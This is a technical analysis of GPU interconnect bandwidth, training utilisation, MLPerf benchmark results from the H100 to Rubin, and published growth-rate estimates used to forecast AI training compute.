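Eight Blackwell GPUs finish the layer 2.3 times as fast as eight H100s. That is less than their 2.5-fold advantage in compute, because their links are only twice as fast. The exchange takes 44% of the total time, up from 38% on the H100s.

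Splitting the layer across all 72 GPUs in the rack is useful only when a single text has to finish as soon as possible. The calculation takes a ninth as long as it does on eight GPUs, but each GPU still has to send and receive almost twice the full set of activations, so the exchange takes eight times as long as the calculation. Nine groups of eight GPUs working in parallel could process nine texts in 1.18 milliseconds, while the 72 GPUs together would need about 6 milliseconds to process them one after another.

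The 72-GPU result also understates delays. Each exchange sends data around the ring twice, which takes 142 steps, so a delay of one microsecond per step would add 0.28 milliseconds to the two exchanges. If the switches added up the numbers instead, the data would skip most of these steps and the transfer time would fall to about 0.30 milliseconds. The same method would reduce the H100 server's time from 1.04 to 0.60 milliseconds.

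For a ring all-reduce, the balance follows a simple rule:

exchange time ÷ calculation time = 2 × (N − 1) × FLOP per NVLink byte ÷ (3 × hidden size)

The number of tokens does not affect the balance between computation and communication, because both grow in proportion to it. A larger hidden size improves the balance, because computation grows with the square of the hidden size and communication only linearly. For a 72-way split to be as well balanced as the H100 server, the hidden size would have to be about 105,000, 13 times that of the example. For a model of ordinary width, the larger NVLink domain therefore helps more by keeping other traffic, such as that between experts, on NVLink than by allowing each layer to be split across more GPUs.

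### The network between racks

GPUs in different NVLink domains communicate over a data-centre network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Each H100 in NVIDIA's eight-GPU server has its own 400 Gb/s network card, which carries 50 GB/s each way. NVLink carries 450 GB/s each way, nine times as much.

Some of this advantage comes from NVLink's limited reach. It connects a small group of GPUs over short distances, so NVIDIA could leave out features that a general network needs, such as putting data packets back in order, and use the space for more ports.

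If the eight H100s in the example exchanged activations at 50 GB/s, the two exchanges would take 9.4 milliseconds instead of 1.04, and the whole layer would take four times as long. Data parallelism works much better over the same network. Suppose many H100 servers each hold a copy of the layer, split across eight GPUs. Each GPU then has 201 MB of gradients and must send about twice that, which takes 8 milliseconds. The backward pass needs about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, or 3.3 milliseconds per text. If each server processes four texts at once, the calculation takes 13 milliseconds, long enough for the exchange to run at the same time without adding to the total.

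The relative gap between NVLink and the outside network has narrowed with Rubin. NVIDIA lists 0.45 TB/s of outside network bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions, so NVLink, at 3 TB/s, is 6.7 times as fast. From the H100 to Rubin, outside network bandwidth grew by a factor of 4.5 and NVLink bandwidth by a factor of 3.3.

Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues examined how these networks would handle a hypothetical model with about 100 trillion parameters, trained in FP4 on GB200 racks, in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024). The model's hidden size is 244,224, and 18 GPUs share each layer. They calculated that a layer's forward pass would take 133 milliseconds and its tensor-parallel exchanges 8.2 milliseconds. The first figure implies about 20 PFLOP/s per GPU, which is the sparse peak, and the second treats NVLink's two-way bandwidth as if it were all available in one direction.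 With the dense peak and one-way bandwidth, both times double, to about 266 and 16 milliseconds. The exchanges still take only 6% as long as the calculation because the layer is so wide. Over the 800 Gb/s network they assume between racks, the exchanges would take 148 milliseconds, or 56% as long as the calculation.

To avoid that, Gherghescu and colleagues use pipeline parallelism between racks, in which different GPUs hold different layers and pass on only the finished activations. Each GPU takes 2.2 milliseconds to send 217 MB to the next layer.

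Their mixture-of-experts version puts more load on the outside network relative to its computation. Each token uses only two of eight experts, which cuts the computation to about a third, but the GPUs still have to exchange gradients for all eight. The researchers conclude that the network would limit training, because the main gradient exchange takes 112 milliseconds and the backward pass only 90. At the dense peak throughput, however, the backward pass would take about 180 milliseconds. The main exchange and a later 66-millisecond step on the same network would just fit within that time if both ran at full speed.

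## How much of the peak does a training run use?

In the runs and benchmarks below, the share of peak throughput that went to useful computation ranges from about 60% for A100s in BF16 to less than 20% for some large or poorly balanced runs. This share fell from the A100 to the H100 and usually falls as a cluster grows, so training speed has grown more slowly than peak throughput.

### Calculating utilisation

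For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, the formula is

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (GPUs × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the computation the model needs, divided by what the GPUs could have done at full speed in the same time. For each parameter and token, the model needs two operations in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. This count excludes operations that a developer repeats to save memory.

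DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so the formula needs the number of parameters that are active for each token, which ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026) gives as 37 billion out of 671 billion. The blogger k-farruh gives the other inputs, which are 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak 16-bit and FP8 throughput but slower NVLink.

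Training the model took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The GPU-hours come to 1.0 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged 327 TFLOP/s. That is 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 17% of its FP8 peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, so the lower figure is a better measure of how busy the hardware was. A forecaster can use either percentage, as long as they multiply it by the peak for the same format.

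The factor of six is also approximate, because it leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. In a later test of the same model on GB300 racks, which contain Blackwell Ultra GPUs, NVIDIA reported 6,338 tokens per second and 1,648 TFLOP/s for each GPU. The formula gives 1,407 TFLOP/s at that speed. NVIDIA's figure is 17% higher, probably because it includes attention and some smaller parts of the model. Counted the same way, DeepSeek's original run would reach 39% of the 16-bit peak.

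### What happens as a cluster grows

The most detailed public measurements come from Fernandez and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on eight-GPU servers. They used A100s and up to 2,048 H100s, and ran fewer tests on V100s. The A100 and H100 runs used BF16. For each set-up, they discarded the first ten training steps and averaged measurements over the next 50.

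Most of the tests used fully sharded data parallelism, a common method that saves memory by giving each GPU only a slice of the model's parameters. Before a GPU calculates a layer, it has to collect the missing slices from the others. After the backward pass, the GPUs add up their gradients and each keeps the part that matches its slice. As in ordinary data parallelism, the exchange adds no time if it can run at the same time as the calculation.

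In the main scaling test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and gave each GPU two texts per step, so the calculation on each GPU took the same time however many GPUs there were. The exchange took longer as GPUs were added, because the software passed the slices around a ring, and a larger ring has more steps. Beyond 128 H100s, the exchange could no longer finish during the calculation, and GPUs had to wait for data.

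Throughput per GPU fell by 37% as the number of GPUs rose from 128 to 2,048, so sixteen times as many GPUs trained only about ten times as fast. Average power per GPU fell only from 658 W to 620 W, which means throughput per watt fell by a third.

Dividing the work differently can recover much of this loss. When the researchers also split each layer across a few GPUs (tensor parallelism), fewer GPUs had to take part in each large exchange. At 2,048 GPUs, this raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 W per GPU. Splitting layers across more than eight GPUs hurt performance because the traffic then had to leave the server.

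Utilisation falls faster when developers add GPUs to finish a fixed amount of work sooner. When each training step processed 32 texts in total, going from 16 to 256 H100s cut utilisation from 40% to less than 15%, so 16 times the hardware gave less than six times the speed. In larger tests with the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, going from 512 to 2,048 GPUs lowered utilisation by more than 30%.

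Not every large run loses this much. The main test used a small model with little work per GPU, and longer texts raised utilisation because they added calculation without adding to the data exchanged between GPUs. NVIDIA did much better with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and reported 85% of the ideal tenfold speedup when going from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell GPUs.

### Faster chips wait more

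Fernandez and colleagues also ran the same training job on A100s and H100s, choosing the best division of work for each. Utilisation was 59.7% on the A100s, or about 186 TFLOP/s per GPU, and 40.8% on the H100s, or about 403 TFLOP/s per GPU. The H100 was therefore 2.2 times as fast as the A100, although its peak is 3.2 times as high.

The researchers attribute the drop to communication, since bandwidth grew much less than compute from the A100 to the H100. The H100 finishes its calculations far sooner but its data exchanges only somewhat sooner, so a smaller share of each exchange can overlap with calculation.

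This also reduces the gain in energy efficiency. Delivered throughput per watt of TDP is 0.47 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 0.58 TFLOP/s for the H100, an improvement of 1.2 times, compared with 1.8 times when calculated from peak throughput.

But utilisation can also rise from one generation to the next. It rose from the V100 to the A100 because the V100 lacked some of the optimised software, including fast attention routines. A forecaster who extrapolated the drop from the A100 to the H100 would have been too pessimistic about Blackwell's utilisation.

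### The same task on successive GPUs

MLPerf Training is a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, the tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. This makes them more useful than raw throughput for comparing number formats, because the measured time includes any extra training needed when lower-precision arithmetic slows learning. NVIDIA tuned and submitted most of the results below, so they are close to the best its hardware could do at the time.

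NVIDIA reports that 512 H100s took 269 minutes on Llama 3.1 405B and 512 GPUs in GB200 racks took 121, both using FP8. In the next round, NVIDIA switched the GB200 to FP4 and added the GB300. The table compares these speeds with each GPU's peak in its main format. The GB200 peaks, 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU in FP8 and 10,000 in FP4, come from the cloud company DataCrunch.

| GPU and main format | Measured speed relative to H100 | Peak relative to H100 | Approximate utilisation |
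|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| GB200, FP8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 39% |
| GB200, FP4 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 28% |
| GB300, FP4 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 25% |

The last column is an estimate. NVIDIA states that the GB200 reached "up to 1,960 TFLOPS" on this task in FP8. The estimate is that figure scaled by the measured speeds, on the assumption that the figure applies to the 512-GPU run.

When both GPUs used FP8, Blackwell achieved 88% of the speedup expected from its specifications, compared with 68% for the H100 over the A100. Its larger NVLink domain probably helped. In its largest run of that round, NVIDIA placed one complete copy of the model on 64 GPUs in each rack, so only the exchange of gradients between copies had to use the slower network.

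Switching to FP4 doubles the GB200's peak speed, but measured training speed rose only about 1.4-fold, and some of that gain came from other software improvements. A run would gain as much if the work that took 57% of its time became twice as fast and the rest stayed the same.

Rubin first appeared in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the GB300 on seven tasks, using the same number of each GPU on each task. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300 GPUs took 8.03 minutes, a speedup of 1.9 times. On the other six tasks, which included small language models, fine-tuning, image generation and reinforcement learning, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

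Rubin's peak is 1.6 times the GB300's at 16 bits, 2.3 times in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8. Every measured speedup is below the FP4 and FP8 ratios, and most are no higher than the 16-bit ratio. The speedups could improve with newer software, which NVIDIA reports has already shortened three of the Rubin tests. MLCommons has not verified those reruns.

In the previous generation, NVIDIA used software changes to raise the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months, or from 26% to 33% of the FP8 peak. Its engineers removed delays while GPUs waited for instructions from the host processor, combined small memory-bound steps with the matrix products around them, and made nearly all of the traffic between experts run at the same time as calculation.

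Results for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adapting the finished model) allow a rough comparison of the H100 and Rubin. NVIDIA measured the GB300 at nearly five times the speed of the H100's generation, and Rubin was 1.5 times as fast as the GB300, which gives a total speedup of about 7. By comparison, Rubin's dense 16-bit peak is 4 times the H100's, and its FP4 peak is nearly 18 times the H100's FP8 peak. The tests used different numbers of GPUs, and part of the speedup came from larger memory, because the whole model fits on one newer GPU and the GPUs no longer have to exchange parts of each layer's results.

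### What short benchmarks leave out

MLPerf tests last minutes, while large training runs last weeks or months. At the speeds NVIDIA reports, the 405B test processes about 3 billion tokens on 512 GPUs, and the DeepSeek-V3 test processes a similar number. DeepSeek's original run processed about 5,000 times as many.

A long run loses time when a GPU fails and the system has to restart from its last saved state. NVIDIA calls the useful work that remains after such interruptions "goodput". Utilisation measured over a few dozen steps excludes these losses, but a forecast that multiplies peak speed by calendar time needs to include them. Patel and Nishball (2025) include reliability in their comparison of Hopper and Blackwell, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, and warn that the comparison is less simple than NVIDIA suggests.

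NVIDIA recommends that large jobs leave part of each 72-GPU rack unused, so that one failure does not stop the whole rack from contributing. Its run with 64 GPUs per rack left 11% of the installed GPUs as spares. The utilisation formula counts only the GPUs assigned to the job, so a forecast based on the number of GPUs a company owns has to subtract the spares.

Published results on how well the newest systems scale are also mixed. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin kept about 97% of the ideal speedup on DeepSeek-V3 when NVIDIA went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. But in the June 2026 round, 8,192 Blackwell-generation GPUs trained the same model in 2.02 minutes, only four times as fast as 1,024 GB300 GPUs in the November round, despite there being eight times as many. The software differed between rounds, and larger clusters often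 process more text per step, which can increase the number of tokens a model needs to reach the target. Even so, 97% would be a poor assumption for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs or more.

### A quarter of the GPUs?

NVIDIA advertises that Rubin trains mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 needs. This is a projection, which NVIDIA labels "subject to change", for a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month.

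To finish training in the same time with a quarter of the GPUs, each GPU must be four times as fast. Rubin's peak is only 3.5 times the GB200's in both FP8 and FP4, so the projection requires Rubin to use a larger share of its peak. It could do so, because it has more memory and a cluster a quarter of the size should lose less time to communication. But the benchmarks so far point to a smaller gain. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page lists the GB300 at up to 1.6 times the speed of the GB200, and Rubin's best result is 1.9 times the GB300. Together these give a speedup of about 3.1, which would reduce the number of GPUs needed to roughly a third. This estimate is generous because it combines the best result from each comparison.

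A forecaster also can't use the projection to work out how many GPUs such a run would need, because NVIDIA doesn't state how many of the 10 trillion parameters are active for each token. For every 100 billion active parameters, the run would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 23,000 PFLOP/s sustained for 30 days. If the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 is a fair baseline, Rubin's 1.9-fold speedup implies about 3,200 TFLOP/s per GPU. The run would then need about 7,200 Rubin GPUs for every 100 billion active parameters, each running at 18% of its FP8 peak or 9% of its FP4 peak.

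### How far has training moved to FP8 and FP4?

FP8 is well established. k-farruh describes DeepSeek-V3 as the first large model to prove FP8 training at production scale.

An FP8 training run still does some of its work in other formats. Until late 2025, NVIDIA's language-model submissions kept the inputs to attention's matrix products in BF16. On Llama 3.1 8B, moving these inputs to FP8 made the attention step up to 1.3 times as fast, but the whole run only 5% faster. By June 2026, NVIDIA had also moved attention in DeepSeek-V3 to an 8-bit format, and it reports no effect on the model's quality.

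NVIDIA made the first FP4 submissions to MLPerf Training in November 2025 and used the format for every language model in that round. The runs reached the same target quality required of runs in larger formats, but NVIDIA switched the last few training steps back to FP8 to improve accuracy. NVIDIA also says that its NVFP4 format gives better accuracy than MXFP4, the industry's standard 4-bit format, for the same number of training tokens. Both are 4-bit formats, so this comparison does not show how much quality FP4 loses relative to FP8 or BF16.

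The MLPerf results show that FP4 can work over a few billion tokens. They cannot rule out small errors that build up over trillions, and they measure a model's performance only against a single target. The case for including FP4 in a forecast is therefore weaker than the case for FP8, especially for a developer who would have to risk months of computing time on it.

Low-precision peaks belong in training forecasts, but only with a utilisation figure measured in the same format. A common shortcut is to assume 40% utilisation, about what Fernandez and colleagues measured on H100s in BF16. For a developer who can train in FP4, the 405B benchmark implies about 3,700 TFLOP/s on the GB300. Applying 40% to the GB300's FP4 peak of 15,000 TFLOP/s gives 6,000, which is 1.6 times too high, and applying it to the 16-bit peak of 2,500 gives 1,000, which is 3.7 times too low. For a developer who stays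 with FP8, the GB200's measured 39% of its FP8 peak is the better starting point.

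## What annual growth rates do the data support?

From the V100 to the B100, peak dense 16-bit throughput grew by about 46% a year, HBM bandwidth by 37%, NVLink bandwidth and FLOPS per watt by 29% each, and TDP by 13%. Published estimates of compute growth range from about 20% to 69% a year, excluding Huang's law, which mixes number formats and comes to 138%. Most of the spread comes from which chips an estimate covers, when it starts and how it treats Tensor Cores.

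### Two ways to calculate a rate

The endpoint method uses only the first and last values:

annual growth rate = (last value ÷ first value)^(1/years) − 1

Compute rose from 125 TFLOP/s on the V100 to 1,750 TFLOP/s on the B100, a 14-fold increase over seven years. This is a growth rate of 45.8% a year (14^(1/7) ≈ 1.458), or a doubling every 1.8 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.458).

The other method uses every value in the series. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage adds the same amount to its logarithm each year, so its logarithms lie on a straight line. Real data scatter around such a line, and the usual technique, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points:

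ln(value) = a + b × year

annual growth rate = e^b − 1

The slope b comes from how far each year t and each logarithm y lie from their averages:

b = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) ÷ Σ(t − mean t)²

The four GPUs fall in years 0, 3, 5 and 7, counting from 2017, and the natural logarithms of their throughput are 4.83, 5.74, 6.90 and 7.47. The least-squares line through these points has a slope of 10.48 ÷ 26.75 = 0.392, which corresponds to throughput growth of 48% a year.

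| V100 to B100 | Total growth | Endpoint rate | Doubling time (years) | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit compute | 14-fold | 46% | 1.8 | 48% |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.9-fold | 37% | 2.2 | 36% |
| NVLink bandwidth | 6-fold | 29% | 2.7 | 28% |
| Dense 16-bit FLOPS per watt | 6-fold | 29% | 2.7 | 29% |
| TDP | 2.3-fold | 13% | 5.7 | 14% |

Compute grew by a factor of 1.46 a year, the product of annual growth factors of 1.29 for efficiency and 1.13 for power.

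The two methods nearly agree because, with only four chips, the first and last largely determine the fitted line. Raising the A100's throughput by 10% would lower the fitted compute rate by 0.4 percentage points, while raising the B100's by 10% would add 1.7 points. Four chips also provide little evidence of how steady the trend is. The 90% confidence interval for the fitted compute rate, which allows for scatter around the line, runs from about 33% to 65% a year.

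### How much the endpoints matter

Replacing the B100 with the 1,000 W B200 raises annual growth in compute from 46% to 51% and in TDP from 13% to 19%, and lowers annual growth in efficiency from 29% to 27%. The table shows the endpoint method's results for several reasonable choices of chips and dates.

| First and last GPU | Years | Compute | HBM bandwidth | NVLink | FLOPS per watt | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
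| V100 to H100 | 5 | 51% | 30% | 25% | 28% | 18% |
| V100 to B100 | 7 | 46% | 37% | 29% | 29% | 13% |
| V100 to B200 | 7 | 51% | 37% | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| V100 to B200, dated 2025 | 8 | 44% | 31% | 25% | 23% | 16% |
| A100 to B100 | 4 | 54% | 41% | 32% | 34% | 15% |

Dating the B200 to 2025 instead of 2024 lowers the annual growth rate of compute by 7 percentage points. Using exact dates instead of whole years has a smaller effect. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware and models, dates the V100 to June 2017 and the B100 to March 2024. Using that 6.7-year interval raises the rate from 46% to 48%.

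The starting chip affects the growth rates most. If the series starts a year earlier, with the P100, compute grows by 74% a year up to the B100 and efficiency by 56%, because the series then includes the introduction of Tensor Cores. Memory growth depends on the starting version even when the series starts with the V100. Capacity grew by 43% a year from the 16 GB V100 to the 192 GB B100, but by only 29% a year from the 32 GB version.

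Compute grew by 36% a year from the V100 to the A100, 78% from the A100 to the H100 and 33% from the H100 to the B100, so no single rate describes a typical year. NVIDIA releases a new architecture every two or three years, so a rate measured over a short period depends heavily on whether that period includes a generation with a large gain.

### The MIT FutureTech trends

A longer series with more chips, such as the MIT FutureTech dataset of 102 NVIDIA GPUs, reduces this problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithms twice, once for all the GPUs and once for 18 top performers from 2007 to 2025. They chose the top performers for each year by averaging peak FP16, FP32 and FP64 throughput, and considered only GPUs with a known release price.

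| | Yearly top GPUs | All 102 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit compute | 68.7% (63–74%) | 62.3% (58–66%) |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% (28–32%) | 22.6% (20–25%) |
| TDP | 8.6% (6–11%) | 4.6% (3–6%) |
| Dense 16-bit FLOPS per watt | 55.4% (49–62%) | 55% (52–59%) |

The ranges in brackets are approximate 90% confidence intervals. Del Sozzo and colleagues show their intervals in a chart but don't list the numbers, so the ranges here are estimated with the standard formula from the sample sizes and R² values they report (R² is the share of variation that each fitted line explains). Their own intervals use a more robust method and may be somewhat wider or narrower.

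The growth-rate intervals for the top GPUs and the full set overlap for compute, so the best chips may not have improved faster than the rest. The bandwidth intervals do not overlap. The full set includes many cheaper cards with conventional graphics memory (GDDR), whose bandwidth grew about 14 percentage points a year more slowly than that of cards with HBM.

The TDP trend for the full set explains only 16% of the variation. Sixty of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 W, largely because a standard PCIe card can draw no more than about 300 W. Even among the top GPUs, a constant rate describes power poorly. TDP grew by about 6% a year from the 2007 model's 171 W to the V100's 300 W, then by about 18% a year to the 1,100 W that the MIT group gives for the B300. A forecast using the fitted 8.6% would have badly underestimated recent growth.

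Del Sozzo and colleagues list several limitations. Their figures are specified peaks and rated power, not measurements. NVIDIA has published less detail about its recent architectures, so they had to infer some values, including single-GPU figures for Blackwell from the totals for eight-GPU boards. They found no reliable release price for about a third of the GPUs. They count a package with two dies as one GPU, so the doubling of silicon in Blackwell appears in the trend as ordinary progress. They also doubt that the trends will continue at these rates.

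The confidence intervals measure how tightly the chips cluster around a steady trend, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the causes of the trend will persist.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that compute doubles every 2.3 years, based on 47 chips commonly used in machine learning from 2010 to 2023, including consumer graphics cards and Google's TPUs. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals that Epoch AI obtained by repeatedly resampling its data. The last column converts each doubling time to an annual growth rate.

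| Quantity | Doubling time (years) | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit compute | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) | 35% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 (3–5) | 19% |
| Memory capacity | 4 (3–6) | 19% |
| 32-bit FLOPS per watt | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) | 26% |

The compute figure is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Only eight chips in the sample had 16-bit throughput on Tensor Cores or similar units, too few to fit a trend, so Epoch AI reported the gain separately. On average, these chips were about eight times as fast in that mode as in 32-bit mode, and the H100 was about 15 times as fast. An eightfold gain equals about seven years of growth at the 32-bit doubling time of 2.3 years. A forecaster who used only that doubling time would have missed most of the improvement in training hardware after 2016.

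Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that efficiency doubles every two years. The estimate is for leading chips, including Meta's MTIA, which was the most efficient at up to 2.1 TFLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, compared with 1.4 for the H100. NVIDIA's flagships improved more slowly, by 28% a year from the V100 to the H100.

Epoch AI's database has since grown to over 180 accelerators. It includes chips that developers used to train notable models, that cloud companies rent out for machine learning, or that manufacturers clearly built for it. In its chart of peak performance, 16-bit throughput grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and Tensor Cores and new number formats bring "additional improvements" on top of that. When Epoch AI introduced the database, it gave an even lower figure of around 20% a year for raw operations per second,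 also excluding those improvements.

The data behind the chart do not fully separate ordinary units from Tensor Cores. The ordinary FP16 series lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s, the speed of its ordinary units, but lists the B200 at 2,200 TFLOP/s, the speed of its Tensor Cores. Comparing the two entries gives a 17-fold gain in two years, but the like-for-like gain is 2.3-fold.

Other current figures from Epoch AI are higher. *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in machine-learning performance per chip at roughly 60% a year since 2015. This is close to the MIT group's result and probably includes the gain from Tensor Cores. The overview also says that efficiency improves by 40% a year and doubles every 2.7 years. These two figures are inconsistent, since doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. The slower rate fits the overview's example of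 the B200, which performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives a growth rate of 49% a year since 2023 for performance per dollar, not speed per chip. Performance per dollar is averaged over what buyers spent in each quarter, so it can rise when buyers switch to a newer GPU, even if NVIDIA releases nothing new.

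### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | Compute | Memory bandwidth | FLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to B100 | 2017–2024 | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, yearly top GPUs | 2007–2025 | 69% | 30% | 55% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all GPUs | 2007–2025 | 62% | 23% | 55% |
| Epoch AI, 47 accelerators, 32-bit compute | 2010–2023 | 35% | 19% | 26% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Epoch AI's to two differences in method. Epoch AI's sample is more varied, so seldom-used chips influence its trend as much as NVIDIA's standard ones. Epoch AI also analyses ordinary units and Tensor Cores separately, whereas the MIT group switches to the Tensor Core figure as soon as a GPU has one. The group argues that the two kinds of unit belong in one series because both take up limited space on the chip.

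Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an economics paper by Baily and colleagues that found a still lower rate, 23% a year, in a broader sample. The sample included mobile, desktop and data-centre GPUs, and the paper counted only 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary units.

Even among GPUs that have Tensor Cores, the growth rate depends on whether throughput is measured on those cores or on ordinary units. In Epoch AI's table, 16-bit throughput on ordinary units rose from 31 TFLOP/s on the V100 to 130 TFLOP/s on the H100, or 33% a year, while throughput on Tensor Cores rose 51% a year. Training relies mainly on Tensor Cores, so the rate for ordinary units is too low for forecasting training throughput.

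The MIT rate overstates repeatable growth because it includes two gains that NVIDIA can make only once. Peak throughput in the MIT group's data rose from 0.35 TFLOP/s in 2007 to 2,250 in 2025, a factor of about 6,400, or 63% a year by the endpoint method. The P100's 16-bit hardware contributed a factor of 2. The V100's Tensor Cores contributed another factor of 4, since they reach 125 TFLOP/s and its ordinary 16-bit units reach 31. Dividing by the combined factor of 8 leaves growth of about 800-fold in 18 years, or 45% a year, which is almost exactly the rate from the V100 to the B100.

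The same adjustment reduces efficiency growth to about 31% a year, close to the 29% from the V100 to the B100. Most of the difference between the long and short series therefore comes from those two changes in 2016 and 2017, and underlying progress was about as fast after them as before.

The fitted rate of 68.7% is higher than the endpoint rate of 63% because a jump near the middle of a series makes the fitted line steeper. Suppose a quantity stayed flat from 2007 to 2025 except for an eightfold jump between 2016 and 2017. The endpoint rate would be 12% a year, but a line fitted to the logarithms of the 19 yearly values would give 18% a year, and neither rate would match the growth in any single year.

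Whether to include one-time jumps like the Tensor Core in a forecast depends on whether similar ones will follow. Del Sozzo and colleagues are right to include them in a history of what GPUs could do, and a forecaster who expects another invention as important as the Tensor Core could justify an annual growth rate above 60%. But no single step since 2017 has raised 16-bit throughput by as much, and NVIDIA's later one-time gains came mainly from smaller number formats.

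The data support annual growth of about 44–51% in dense 16-bit compute for NVIDIA's flagship GPUs since 2017, and of 30% or slightly more in memory bandwidth. Bandwidth grew by 30% a year from the V100 to the H100. Blackwell raised the average to 37%, but the B300 added no bandwidth in 2025, lowering it to 31%. Epoch AI's lower figure of 19% comes from a sample that includes cards without HBM and ends before Blackwell.

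Efficiency grew by 23–29% a year, depending on which Blackwell version and date are used. NVLink bandwidth grew by 25–29% a year, but that estimate is based on only four generations. Neither Epoch AI nor the MIT group fitted a trend for NVLink bandwidth.

### How one wrong figure changes a rate

A correct method gives the wrong rate if one of its inputs is wrong. In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) ask whether self-driving cars could send their computation to data-centre GPUs. They project the speed of those GPUs from peak FP16 throughput of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100, 990 for the H100, 2,250 for the B200 and 3,750 for the B300. The endpoint rate from the A100 to the B300 is (3,750 ÷ 312)^(1/5) − 1, or 64% a year.

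Epoch AI lists the B300 at 2,500 TFLOP/s, which is too high. That is the speed of the version in NVIDIA's liquid-cooled racks. By NVIDIA's specifications, the B300 on an eight-GPU board only matches the B200's 2,250 TFLOP/s, which is the value the MIT group uses. Using 2,250 instead of 2,500 lowers the growth rate from 52% to 48% a year.

The error probably comes from dividing the B300's dense FP4 peak of 15,000 TFLOP/s by four, which gives 3,750. Dividing by four was correct for the B200 but not for the B300.

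The error has a limited effect on the paper's main subject. Parsa and colleagues estimate that a B300 would need 153 milliseconds for one driving decision by a large model, including 114 milliseconds to read memory. With a corrected peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, the remaining time would rise from 39 to about 58 milliseconds, which would increase the total by 13%. The error affects the projection more because it raises both the starting value and the growth rate. Correcting both would roughly halve the throughput that Parsa and colleagues project for 2030, even though they assume that growth slows over time.

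If the endpoint is too high by a factor of k, the estimated yearly growth factor, 1 + r, is too high by a factor of k^(1/years). Here k is 1.5 if the correct value is 2,500. That error raises the yearly factor by 8.4%, from 1.52 to 1.64, when growth is measured over five years, but would raise it by only 2.3% over 18 years. Mistaking a sparse figure for a dense one is a larger error, because k is then 2. Using the B200's sparse 4,500 TFLOP/s would make growth from the V100 appear to be 67% a year instead of 51%.

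Fitting a line does little to reduce the effect of one wrong value when the series is short. A fit to all four GPUs in the paper gives annual growth of 63% with the wrong value and 53% with 2,500. In the MIT group's series of 18 top GPUs, replacing 2,250 with 3,750 would raise the fitted rate only from 68.7% to about 70%.

Comparing each chip with its predecessor is a quicker way to catch errors than using a longer series. For example, a 16-bit figure of 3,750 TFLOP/s would make the B300 67% faster than the B200 after one year, with the same number of dies and a similar manufacturing process. A gain that large is implausible enough to justify rechecking the datasheet.

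## How are growth rates turned into forecasts of training hardware?

Forecasters use past growth rates to project the specifications of a future GPU, then estimate how much training a developer could do with the number of GPUs it can buy and power. If the V100-to-B100 growth rates continued, a 2030 GPU would reach about 18 PFLOP/s in BF16. A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, would need about 1.8 million of these GPUs for 90 days. With other published growth rates, the number ranges from 1.0 to 3.9 million.

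### The identity behind most forecasts

training compute = number of GPUs × peak throughput × utilisation × time

According to Epoch AI, Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At their peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s each, those GPUs could have performed 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 41%.

The growth rate a forecaster needs depends on what limits the number of GPUs. If a developer can get a fixed number of GPUs, training compute grows with peak throughput, at 46% a year on the V100-to-B100 trend. If electricity is the limit, compute grows only with FLOPS per watt, at 29% a year. If money is the limit, compute grows with performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates has risen 49% a year since 2023.

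At these rates, peak throughput would grow 4.5-fold over four years but efficiency only 2.8-fold. A forecaster who applied the throughput growth rate to a site with a fixed power supply would overestimate its computing power by 60%.

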